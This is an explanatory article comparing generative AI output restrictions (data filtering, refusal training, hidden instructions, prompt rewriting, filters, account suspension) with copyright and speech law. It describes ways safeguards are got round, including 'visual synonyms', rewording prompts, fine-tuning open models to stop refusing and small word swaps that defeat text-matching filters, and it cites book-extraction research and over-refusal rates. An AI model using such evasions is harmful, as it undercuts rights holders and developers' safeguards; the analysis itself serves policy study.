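# Self-Censorship by Generative AI Compared with Legal Enforcement

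## How AI systems withhold outputs, and where the law can act

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video in response to a user's request, or prompt. Developers, the companies that train these systems and run them as services, stop them from producing some of what users ask for, including many things that no law forbids. Such a measure is an output restriction, also called self-censorship. Neither term implies that the restriction is wrong.

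The main alternative to restricting outputs is to enforce the law against whoever makes or spreads unlawful content. A restriction prevents the content from being made, while a lawsuit or prosecution comes afterward, when a court can examine what happened. To illustrate both approaches, suppose a user asks an image service for a picture of Bart Simpson, a character Disney owns, on a skateboard for a child's birthday invitation.

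### Where a developer can stop the picture

A developer can first limit a model's outputs by choosing its training data, the captioned pictures from which the model learns to draw. If the data includes no pictures of Bart, the model will draw him badly or not at all, regardless of who asks or why, even if the request comes from Disney's own animators. Filters on training data also tend to remove more than their target. OpenAI found that its filters against sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women, which biased the model against generating women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an account of that image model's risks and safeguards, the company then loosened the broad filters and aimed narrower ones at the worst material.

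The next method is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of requests to decline. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. In ChatGPT, a chat model receives the request first and can refuse it before calling the image generator. Because the chat model processes the whole conversation, it can detect a request that describes Bart without naming him, though rewording the request may get a different answer. Developers also train models to steer a request toward something acceptable instead of declining it. For example, a model might draw a different boy on a skateboard instead of Bart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI ran prompts designed to break its rules, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke them, compared with 6.7% from a "thinking" mode trained to steer requests in this way.

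A developer can also place instructions ahead of the user's message, where the user does not normally see them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces a long set of such instructions, including rules on copyright. The developer can change instructions quickly, without retraining the model, but they work only as well as the model follows them.

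A chat model can be required to rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image generator. ChatGPT did this for DALL·E 3, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. A test prompt for "Lebron James as a jockey" became one for a professional basketball player as a jockey. Bart Simpson would become a cartoon boy with spiky hair. The user gets a different picture from the one requested and may never learn why. Even when the prompt named no public figures, an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew them.

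Developers also use filters, separate programs that check what goes into the image generator and what comes out. An input filter can check only the prompt and any picture the user uploads. A list of forbidden names blocks "Bart Simpson" with very little computation but misses "yellow boy with a slingshot". OpenAI's testers called such substitutes visual synonyms; their example was asking for "red liquid" to get blood. An output filter examines the finished picture, so it can catch Bart whatever the prompt said, but only after the developer has used the computing power to generate him. It can also miss something small, such as a Bart poster on a bedroom wall. OpenAI had this problem with its filter for sexual imagery, whose first version caught one of 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offending area. The company then cleaned its training labels, trained the filter on pictures with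 an offending patch pasted in, and had it check three crops of every image. The improved filter caught 50 of the 64. Developers have more to check in video, and OpenAI's *Sora 2* card lists output frames and transcripts of the audio. Text services can compare a reply with known books and lyrics.

The filters overlap, but each catches pictures that the other misses. In the tests of Images 2.0 in standard mode, graders found 685 pictures that broke OpenAI's rules. The image check flagged 598 of them and the prompt check flagged 529. The prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed, and 27 got past both.

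Finally, the developer can suspend the account. Suspension does nothing about the first picture, but it is based on what a person keeps asking for, which no single check can reveal. To police biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

Most of these methods depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright across the AI supply chain, separates the model, which it calls "an inert artifact", from the service in which a company embeds it. The hidden instructions, the rewriting, both filters and the account all belong to the service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without that service. Only the effects of the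 developer's choice of training data and refusal training remain in the downloaded model. The user can undo both by training the model further, either to stop refusing or, with a modest set of pictures, to draw a character it never learned.

### Where the law can reach the same picture

Copyright law can apply to the picture at three stages: training, generation and distribution. Training means copying existing pictures of Bart into a dataset and building a model from them. Generation means making the new picture, and distribution means publishing, selling or sending it. Whether any harm arises before distribution is disputed. The user, the developer and the platform could each be liable. A platform here is a service, such as a social network, on which people share finished content. Sometimes one company builds a model and another runs it, so *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2025),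 a guide from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, distinguishes developers from operators.

At the training stage, only the developer or whoever assembled the data could be liable. Copying a protected work without permission is direct infringement, and Atkinson and Morrison (2024) stress in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that it requires neither knowledge nor intent. The usual defence is fair use, a US doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying. They report that in 2024 most legal scholars thought training was probably fair use and outputs were harder to defend.

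When an AI system generates a copy of a protected image, the law must decide who made it, since the user wrote the prompt but the developer's machines produced the picture. Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025, arguing that Midjourney itself reproduces and displays their characters. One example in the complaint was the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). If a court agrees, the developer is a direct infringer even if its intentions were good.

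If the user made the copy, the developer can still be vicariously or contributorily liable. Vicarious liability applies to a company that has the right and ability to control the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Atkinson and Morrison say a company hosting a model can probably install guardrails, which may be enough to show control. Contributory liability used to require a material contribution made with knowledge of the infringement, and their example was a host who learns that its model is producing Nintendo characters and does nothing. That example is now doubtful. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court cleared an internet provider of contributory liability for its customers' piracy because it had neither induced the infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog. The Stanford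 Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of the case lists inducement and a tailored service as the only remaining grounds for contributory liability.

A developer's advertising may therefore matter more than its knowledge of infringement. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let the studios' claims proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video service Hailuo. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge found inducement plausible because MiniMax had allegedly promoted Hailuo with the studios' own characters. Specific product features can also matter. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a ruling that let a contributory claim proceed against the chipmaker NVIDIA because its toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books. Midjourney has cited the Supreme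 Court's Cox decision in its dispute with Disney. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the decision still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. None of this affects direct or vicarious liability, so a developer that hosts its model still has a reason to filter.

Once an image is distributed, the law can also act through the platform. If the parent posts the invitation on a social network, Disney can send a takedown notice, and under US copyright law a platform that promptly removes what a user posted generally escapes damages. The other means of enforcement are slower or rarer. In a private suit, a US court can order the defendant to stop and award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful copying for profit, but that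 is a risk mainly for someone selling thousands of Bart T-shirts and very unlikely to affect the parent. Regulators do little about single pictures, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the European Commission can fine those that lack one. In the United States, most enforcement is through private suits. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 by the end of August 2026. These suits take time, and PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, fifteen months after Disney sued, a magistrate judge was still settling how Midjourney would hand over its training data.

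A court takes longer than a filter, but it gets facts that the filter lacks. Fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A filter can partly assess the amount taken by examining the picture, but it has no reliable evidence of the purpose or the market effect, and it cannot check whether the user holds a licence. The invitation, a parody, a licensed advertisement and a counterfeit T-shirt might all use the same image.

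### Leaks and wrongful refusals

A restriction can fail by letting prohibited content through (a leak, or false negative) or by blocking a lawful and harmless request (a wrongful refusal, or false positive).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 are unlawful. Its filter blocks 95% of the unlawful requests and 2% of the lawful ones. It therefore stops 4,750 unlawful requests, lets 250 through, and wrongly blocks 19,900 of the 995,000 lawful requests. About four in five of the 24,650 refusals are mistakes, even though the filter is right about 98% of the time, because lawful requests far outnumber unlawful ones.

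The proportion depends heavily on how common unlawful requests are. If *p* is their share, the fraction of refusals that are mistakes is 0.02(1 − *p*) / [0.02(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*]. With the same filter and the same million requests:

| Unlawful share | Leaks | Wrongful refusals | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 19,980 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 19,900 | 81% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 19,600 | 51% |
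| 10% | 5,000 | 18,000 | 16% |

A filter that is tolerable on a service popular with counterfeiters may be a nuisance in a school. Whether it is worth having also depends on how bad one leak is compared with one wrongful refusal, which the table does not measure. A leaked sexual image of a real person is much worse than a leaked cartoon.

Developers face this trade-off in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of its 2025 image generator on prompts from outside testers who were trying to defeat it. With the filters alone, 4.5% of results were leaks and 5.9% were wrongful refusals, judged by OpenAI's own policies, not by the law. Adding refusals by the chat model cut leaks to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the same change cut leaks only from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%.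 If the invented example used 0.7% instead of 2%, about three refusals in five would still be mistakes.

In the test of Images 2.0, 27 pictures that broke the rules got past both checks. They made up 3.9% of the rule-breaking pictures and 0.9% of all pictures generated, and either figure could be mistaken for "the leak rate". The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can follow OpenAI's progress in reducing leaks but can't tell whether it led to more wrongful refusals.

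### Four relations between restriction and law

In the simplest case, the developer acts alone. OpenAI's image generators have refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, although copyright does not protect a style as such. The company cited concern among artists. A user who objects has no claim under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech against restriction by governments, not private companies.

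Elsewhere, the law requires the restriction. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, make providers responsible for keeping prohibited content out of its outputs. The state then decides what to suppress, even though companies do the filtering.

AI companies often restrict outputs because they fear liability, even when no statute requires the restriction. OpenAI said it had DALL·E 3 rewrite or refuse some prompts because of possible copyright and trademark problems, and conceded that it could not anticipate every case. A company in this position can be held liable for an unlawful output but loses little when it wrongly refuses a request, so it has reason to block too much. Lawyers use the term "collateral censorship" when an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech because it fears liability for some of what they say. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, reduces that fear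 by shielding online services from most liability for content that others supply. It does not cover copyright claims, and it is doubtful whether images or text that a developer's own model generates count as content supplied by others.

In the fourth relation, the law limits how much can be suppressed. Legislators can forbid a company to suppress lawful opinions, as Texas did for the largest social networks in 2021, and courts can strike down a statute that compels too much suppression. United States courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws subjected to this test fail, so a developer may be free to adopt a rule that a legislature could not impose.

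## The arguments for and against restriction by developers

Whether a developer should adopt a rule is a separate question from whether it is allowed to. The arguments for restriction mostly concern how harm happens and who can prevent it, while the arguments against mostly concern who writes the rules and how well a filter can apply them.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction by developers is that it is better to stop harmful content before it exists, because some harms cannot be undone, courts act only after harm has occurred, and a generator can make thousands of pictures in the time a lawyer takes to draft one complaint. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a deepfake (a realistic AI-made picture or recording of something that did not happen) that spreads in the last days of an election campaign,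 when no later remedy can take back the votes. The guide also gives the best counterargument, which is that prevention requires someone to predict the harm. This is hard for a model with so many uses, so a rule written in advance tends to be too broad. Responding afterward lets lawmakers learn which harms actually occur. This counterargument is weaker where the harm is already familiar, as with sexual images of real people.

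A second argument relies on a common principle in the economics of law, that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be the one to prevent it. A developer can build one filter for every user. Without it, each platform would have to check what people upload, and each victim would have to search the internet for pictures of herself. The developer therefore seems able to prevent the harm most cheaply. But the developer pays only for the computing, while users lose out when the filter wrongly refuses their requests. If most of its refusals are mistakes, as in the earlier example, the filter is a cheap way to prevent harm only if lawful users lose little, and they lose less when it refuses party invitations than when it refuses political cartoons.

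Victims also have trouble using the courts, because they may be unable to identify the user who harmed them, and even if they can, a lawsuit may cost more than it recovers. If the law leaves these victims without a remedy, someone else has to protect them, and the developer is able to do so. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that developers initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas victims are the first to bear the cost of enforcement after the fact. The guide's main concern is people who cannot afford a lawyer and large groups whose members each lose too little to sue. Disney fits neither description, so this argument is much stronger for protecting private individuals than for protecting film studios. A legislature could also help victims by other means, such as requiring platforms to remove certain images or letting victims sue the developer.

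The last argument is that if somebody ought to restrain awful speech and the constitution prevents legislators from doing so, the job falls to private companies. Daphne Keller, who writes on platform regulation at Stanford, uses the phrase "lawful but awful" for speech that the law protects but many people consider offensive, harmful or dangerous. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, she says that every legal system that respects human rights has such a category, and that the American one is especially wide. The think tank The Future of Free Speech likewise rates United States law as the most protective of speech in relation to generative AI.

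The argument for restriction by developers is weakest in assuming that somebody ought to restrain what generative AI produces. Courts protect unpopular speech partly because they trust nobody to choose which opinions people may hear, and a company is not obviously a better judge than a legislature. Still, a developer whose model refuses to write a racist joke has not stopped the user from writing one, so a refusal interferes with speech less than a ban does.

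### Restriction out of fear of the law

The defence of private restraint assumes that developers act on their own judgement, but they often act because they fear a lawsuit, which produces the collateral censorship described earlier. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller, Eleazer Smith, under a city ordinance for possessing an obscene book in his shop. The Court struck down the ordinance even though the book had no constitutional protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who had to answer for every book would stock fewer of them, and his burden "would become the public's burden". *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, applies the case to AI companies.

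The incentive to refuse can be very strong when each answer earns little. Suppose an image service makes half a cent of profit on each picture, and every infringing picture costs it the minimum copyright award of $750. The service then loses money, on average, by answering any request with more than a 1 in 150,000 chance of infringing. If only one infringing picture in a thousand leads to an award, the threshold rises to 1 in 150. At that threshold, the service earns no more, on average, by answering 150 requests, 149 of them lawful, than by refusing them all. The calculation leaves out the main pressure against refusing, which is the loss of customers who tire of refusals and cancel.

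Vague statutes make the problem worse, because a company cannot tell what it must remove. Keller's example is SESTA/FOSTA, a US law that nominally targeted illegal content but was so unclear that platforms also took down lawful sexual content and discussions of sex work. More recent bills require platforms to improve their "design" or "risk mitigation" without specifying which speech they cover. Keller asked a version of ChatGPT customised for this area of law what one such bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to keep from children. The chatbot listed nine categories, including violent content, although the Supreme Court has held that California could not keep violent video games from minors.

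ChatGPT is no authority on the law, but Keller worries that people trying to comply with the law would read it the same way. She suggests that the most honest course for legislators may be to ban the speech openly and let courts decide whether the ban is justified. She would prefer to give users more control over what they see, though she accepts that this would not satisfy people who want nobody to see the material. Her analysis also qualifies the argument that private restraint may be the only restraint available. If a company suppresses lawful speech for fear of breaking a vague statute, the state has indirectly imposed a restriction that the constitution forbids it to impose directly.

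### The case against restriction

Developers lack the authority to make rules about what people may say or read if such rules need the checks that apply to legislators and courts. Voters can remove legislators, and courts give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals. Keller points out that US and EU law on removing online posts gives users a way to contest a mistaken removal. By contrast, someone whose prompt a chatbot refuses can usually only reword it. Defenders of restriction answer that newspaper editors are also unelected and need no mandate to reject a letter. The comparison works as long as people can turn to another chatbot after a refusal, as a rejected writer can try another newspaper.

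Surveys suggest that the public wants limits but does not want companies to set them alone. The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 through YouGov and some of its partners. Respondents strongly supported restrictions on generative AI by both governments and technology companies. *People want AI regulation*, an article by the think tank's executive director for the American free-speech group FIRE, reports that at least a plurality in every country except Taiwan wanted governments and companies to regulate it together. No more than 38% of respondents in any country approved of deepfakes of politicians. Fewer than half in every country supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag.

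People were more willing to leave social networks unregulated or to let the companies regulate themselves. In an earlier survey by The Future of Free Speech, people in two-thirds of the countries preferred regulation by the social media companies. The think tank campaigns against censorship, so its findings on AI are easier to believe because they go against its own position. However, they do not show that people trust the regulators. In a poll that FIRE ran in May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Popular support also does little to justify a rule that suppresses an unpopular minority's speech, since constitutional protection exists largely to stop majorities from doing that.

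Another objection is that filters cannot detect purpose or context. *Mapping AI Policy* makes the general point that controls applied early in the process from training to use are blunter than those applied late. Whether a fake news report is misinformation or satire depends on how people distribute and receive it, which happens only after it is generated. According to the guide, context hardly matters for some material, such as sexual images of children, so a blunt control does little harm there. A company that runs a specialised service may also know more about its users than the model's developer does. It could verify that a customer is a newspaper cartoonist and loosen its rules accordingly, although checking and monitoring customers is expensive.

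If a few developers serve most users, one company's bad rule affects a large share of them, and those it refuses have few alternatives. Pressure to restrict may reduce the number of developers further. Willems, in *AI Didn't Break Copyright Law* (2026), argues that making developers responsible for copyright in outputs would favour Google, OpenAI and Meta, which can pay for lawyers, sophisticated filters and partnerships with rights holders, while a start-up or an open-source project cannot. However, a statute also sets one limit for everybody, and a user who dislikes it cannot switch to another. Competition between developers may lead them to cut corners on safety to win customers.

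Developers can also drop a rule whenever they like, so nobody can rely on it. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, apparently because Google had tuned it to show diverse people. After a public outcry, Google paused the generation of images of people. Barthold cites the episode to show how much control a developer has over its model's outputs. Being able to drop a restriction quickly is useful when the restriction is bad, since repealing a bad statute can take years, but it is a weakness for the people a restriction protects. A woman whose face a service refuses to put into sexual images has no say if the service changes its policy, unless a law also forbids the images.

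Finally, users can move to open-weight models. Willems writes that once a model's parameters are public, "compliance is voluntary", because a rights holder can sue Meta but cannot stop someone in Belarus from hosting an unrestricted version. He expects a two-tier market, with restricted American services for business and foreign or open models for everyone else. The usual reply is that most people will not go to the trouble, but the few who do may make most of the pictures. Suppose 1,000 people want a prohibited image. When a service refuses, 900 of them give up, each of whom would have made one picture. The other 100 switch to an open model and make 50 each. The restriction has then prevented only 15% of the pictures, even though 90% of the people gave up.

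When a developer restricts its model, the most determined users switch to another, leaving people with lawful requests to put up with the wrongful refusals. A law against making or sharing an image applies whichever model produced it, though someone must still find the user.

### Shavell's four tests

Many of these arguments concern when to control a risk in advance and when to let victims sue. The standard analysis of that choice, legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), compares liability, under which a wrongdoer pays after causing harm, with regulation, under which a public authority sets requirements beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the victim is likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. Output restrictions also work in advance, so the same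 factors help to show where advance control does better than lawsuits. They are not regulation in Shavell's sense, however, because a company writes them.

A man might upload a photograph of a colleague to an image service and ask for a sexual picture of her. A cartoonist might ask the same service for a picture of an elderly Bart Simpson still in fourth grade, to mock how long the show has run.

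Liability has the advantage when the people carrying out an activity know more about it than the rule-maker does. The cartoonist knows what the joke is, where it will appear and who will see it. A developer writing a general rule knows none of this, but a court can hear evidence about it later. With the sexual image, a developer can learn nearly everything that matters from the request. The only important fact missing is whether the colleague consented, and the developer can reasonably assume that she did not.

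How well liability deters a wrongdoer depends on both his ability to pay and the chance of a successful lawsuit. He compares the benefit of an act with what he expects to pay for it, which is roughly the probability of a successful suit multiplied by the harm or his wealth, whichever is smaller. Suppose the sexual image does $100,000 of harm, its maker has $10,000, and the colleague has a 5% chance of identifying and successfully suing him. He expects to pay 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. Now suppose the cartoon infringes copyright and does $1,000 of harm, which the cartoonist can pay, and Disney has a 50% chance of suing and winning. Leaving aside statutory damages, the cartoonist also expects to pay $500. Liability therefore deters both acts equally, even though the first does a hundred times more harm. The colleague may also decline to sue because a case would draw attention to the image, and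 money cannot fully compensate her.

Running costs also favour liability for the parody. Courts spend money only on disputes that someone brings, and most parodies never cause one. To judge parodies properly, a developer would have to examine every request and use human reviewers for the difficult ones. For the sexual image, checking each upload costs little compared with tracing an anonymous user, and it blocks few pictures anyone has a good reason to make. All four tests therefore favour advance control for the sexual image and liability for the parody, but they do not show whether a developer or a legislature should write the advance rule.

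*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel 2023) applies the tests for choosing between liability and regulation to errors in ChatGPT's answers. Its example is a lawyer who copies a mistaken statement about stolen goods into a court filing. Developers know more than regulators about the available precautions and their cost, which favours liability. The cost of regulation also favours liability, partly because a developer can move its servers to a country with looser rules. If the developer has enough money to pay damages, that favours liability too. The risk that nobody will sue favours regulation, because the harm from misinformation is spread across many people and the model may have changed by the time anyone sues. Sarel concludes that the tests tend to support liability, provided the law can make the threat of a suit credible.

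The liability in this analysis falls on the developer, and a developer that expects to pay for bad outputs will restrict them. Sarel notes that potential defendants who think courts might make mistakes take excessive precautions to make their care obvious, which for an AI company could mean more refusals. Developers may know more than regulators today, but Ramakrishnan notes that the prospect of liability can discourage developers of the most advanced models from investigating and disclosing their risks.

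### Whether to leave private generation alone

Willems argues that copyright enforcement fits best at distribution. His premises are that copyright harm comes from lost sales, lost audiences and brand damage, that these occur only when someone distributes a work, and that most generated content is never shared. His example is Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game character owned by Sega. Someone who paints Sonic at home bothers nobody. Posting the painting on Instagram may technically infringe copyright, but Sega will almost certainly ignore it. If the painter sells it, they compete with Sega.

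He also argues that control at the earlier stages does not work. A model trained only on lawful material would still learn what Sonic looks like, because reviews, news articles and photographs of licensed toys all show him. At generation, a filter would have to treat parody, experiment and coincidence alike, and users could get around banned phrases. Damages designed for occasional human copying would become absurd, since one runaway script making millions of Mario pictures could in theory bankrupt a provider. He points out that Adobe Illustrator does not restrict which characters people draw.

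This argument is persuasive for pictures such as Bart Simpson on a birthday invitation. The purpose and market effect of the copying are much easier to judge once someone has published the picture or put it up for sale. Waiting until then does Disney little harm, and the developer doesn't have to guess how the picture will be used.

Even within copyright, the argument has gaps. Copyright covers copying as well as distribution, so tolerance of private fan art is mostly a matter of custom. A subscription service also differs from a person painting at home because it charges to produce the picture. If Midjourney's customers would otherwise have bought licensed pictures of Disney's characters, Disney loses sales even if nobody posts the generated ones. Enforcement at distribution can also come too late, since a film that thousands of people have copied is hard to withdraw. Willems himself calls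 such enforcement "late and imperfect". He expects that making platforms responsible would drive much fan art off the internet, and he endorses none of the available solutions outright.

His argument fails when making the image is itself the harm. A man who makes a sexual picture of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop has used her body for a purpose she never agreed to. He wrongs her even if she loses no sales and nobody else sees the picture. The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar distinction. It held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a man could keep obscene films in his own home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to punish private possession of sexual images of children. Distribution is also the wrong test when the user is the person at risk. A chatbot that encourages a user to attempt suicide does harm even though nothing is published.

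Willems's rule therefore suits harms that depend on an audience or a market. It covers most political deception, because a fake video misleads nobody until voters see it, but the damage may be done before anyone can take the video down.

### Whether AI outputs are protected speech

Developers' own rules will matter more if the First Amendment protects AI output, because most laws that restrict output based on its content will then face strict scrutiny. Without that protection, legislatures could impose many of these restrictions themselves. Scholars disagree about whether AI output is protected, and courts have only begun to consider the question. One federal judge expressed doubt that it is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

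Barthold argues for protection on two grounds. The first is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Postal Service withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The right belonged to the reader, so on this view it does not matter that a chatbot has no rights. The second ground is editorial control. A developer chooses training data, sets objectives and decides what the model will refuse, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority described social networks' choices about ranking and removing posts as protected editorial activity, although it did not need to do so to decide the case.

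Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that speech requires a human being who means to convey something. A black armband worn to protest against the Vietnam War is protected speech, while scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. Developers neither intend nor foresee the particular sentences a large model produces, and the model intends nothing. They conclude that the output is not speech, so listeners have no constitutional right to receive it, just as nobody has a constitutional right to hear a parrot. They add that companies disown their models' outputs when it suits them. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views.

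*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) takes a position between the two. Salib agrees that outputs are nobody's protected speech, because a developer does not speak through its model, just as a parent does not speak through a child. But people listen to AI systems and use them to write, and the First Amendment gives some protection to listening and to the tools of speech. Laws that burden these usually face less demanding tests, such as intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law's means to be substantially related to an important government interest.

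Salib disagrees with Atkinson and colleagues about whether a listener's right depends on the speaker. *Lamont* fits Salib's view better, because the American reader had a right to receive the pamphlets even if their foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. Atkinson and colleagues can still answer that those authors were human beings who meant what they wrote. No earlier case settles the matter, because until recently nearly all text had a human author.

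The other disagreement is over how much control makes someone an editor. Barthold relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade kept their protection even though they let in almost everyone and did not edit the marchers' messages. But a parade organiser can at least see who is marching, while a developer cannot foresee most of what its model will write. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts decide case by case, using evidence such as how much human prompts shape the output, and thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to humans.

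The two sides are closest on the restrictions themselves. Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs its model towards a particular output, though they say an insignificant filter cannot turn everything the model produces into speech. A rule against drawing politicians is a human decision that the developer makes in advance and can explain. On that reasoning, a developer's refusals may be better protected than its model's answers, because a law ordering the developer to abandon the rule would raise a stronger constitutional objection than a law about output that nobody planned.

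## Books, song lyrics and computer code

A rule against reproducing copyrighted text is easier to automate than most rules, because a program can compare a reply with the original word by word. Developers have run such filters for years, and a group of music publishers has a court order requiring one company to keep its filters in place. It is less clear how much a filter legally helps a developer that trained on the text without permission, and courts in Munich and California have reached different conclusions.

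### Why models repeat their training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text. When it predicts badly, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. A passage that appears only once usually has little effect on the parameters. The chorus of a famous song appears on hundreds of lyrics sites, and after enough repetitions the model can recite it by predicting each word from the ones before. The same happens with code, since programmers copy popular functions and licence notices from one project to the next. Larger models tend to memorise more.

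*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its parameters hold the text in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that text in its output. An output filter can prevent extraction, but the memorised text remains in the parameters.

### How a matching filter works

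To build the filter's index, the developer cuts each protected text into overlapping runs of a few words, say five, and stores a short numerical code for each run. The filter cuts each reply from the model into runs in the same way, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and looks up each run in the index. It joins neighbouring runs that match the same text into a longer match, and blocks the reply if that match reaches a set length.

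Suppose the limit is 12 words and the index contains an invented song with the line "The harbour lights are burning low tonight and every boat I loved has sailed away from me". The line has 17 words, which make 13 overlapping runs of five words. If the model recites the line exactly, all 13 runs match and the filter blocks the reply. If it instead writes "lamps" for "lights" and "ship" for "boat", eight of the runs no longer match. The other five form one match of six words and another of seven, both under the limit, so the line passes even though 15 of its 17 words are unchanged.

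Suppose a music critic asks a model to tidy up a review that quotes a line from a song and complains that its harbour imagery is a cliché. The model's copyright filter finds a 17-word match with the lyric and blocks the review. Quoting one line of a song to criticise it is normally fair use in the United States, and European copyright law also has an exception for quotation. The filter blocks the review anyway because it checks only the words, which are the same as in a pirated copy of the lyric.

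Lowering the limit to seven words would catch the reworded verse, but it would also start to block phrases that people write independently. Cooper's example of a phrase too ordinary to prove copying is "two cups on the table". Researchers usually want a match of about 37 words before they call it evidence of memorisation, but a lyrics filter needs a lower limit because many choruses are shorter than that. The filter also cannot catch a song that is missing from its index, and it will block *Frankenstein* unless someone has left out books whose copyright has expired.

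GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, has a filter of this type. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares the suggested code and some of the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If it finds a match or near match, the user doesn't see the suggestion.

Unlike most output restrictions, Copilot's filter on code that matches public code is optional. A programmer with an individual account can allow matching code, and Copilot can then show where the code came from and under what licence. This option suits software because anyone may reuse much of the public code on GitHub under conditions such as crediting its author, and a programmer who knows the source can meet those conditions. In 2023, Microsoft gave businesses a reason to keep the filter on by promising to defend customers sued over its assistants' output as long as they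 used the built-in safeguards.

Programmers who sued GitHub in 2022 claimed that Copilot had stripped the copyright notices from their code. A federal judge in California dismissed that claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown identical copies, and they appealed. Under the judge's reading of the statute, changing a few words can defeat the legal claim, just as it can defeat an exact-match filter.

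### How much gets through

Researchers have known for years that exact matching misses near copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from repeating any long run of its training text exactly. The model still produced memorised passages with small changes, sometimes when nobody was trying to get round the filter.

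*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on eleven books still in US copyright and two whose copyright had expired. It counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the share of the first *Harry Potter* novel that each model reproduced, and the length in words of the longest passage it reproduced from that book and from each of two others.

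| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* | Longest passage, *Harry Potter* | Longest passage, *The Hobbit* | Longest passage, *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 205 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the other results were 10% of the book or less, and no model reproduced any of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. The models also failed to reproduce a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended, which is good evidence that the other passages were memorized from training data. The figures can't be used to rank the four models because the test conditions differed between them, and newer models have since superseded all four. The researchers were also trying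 to obtain the books, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user receives a chapter.

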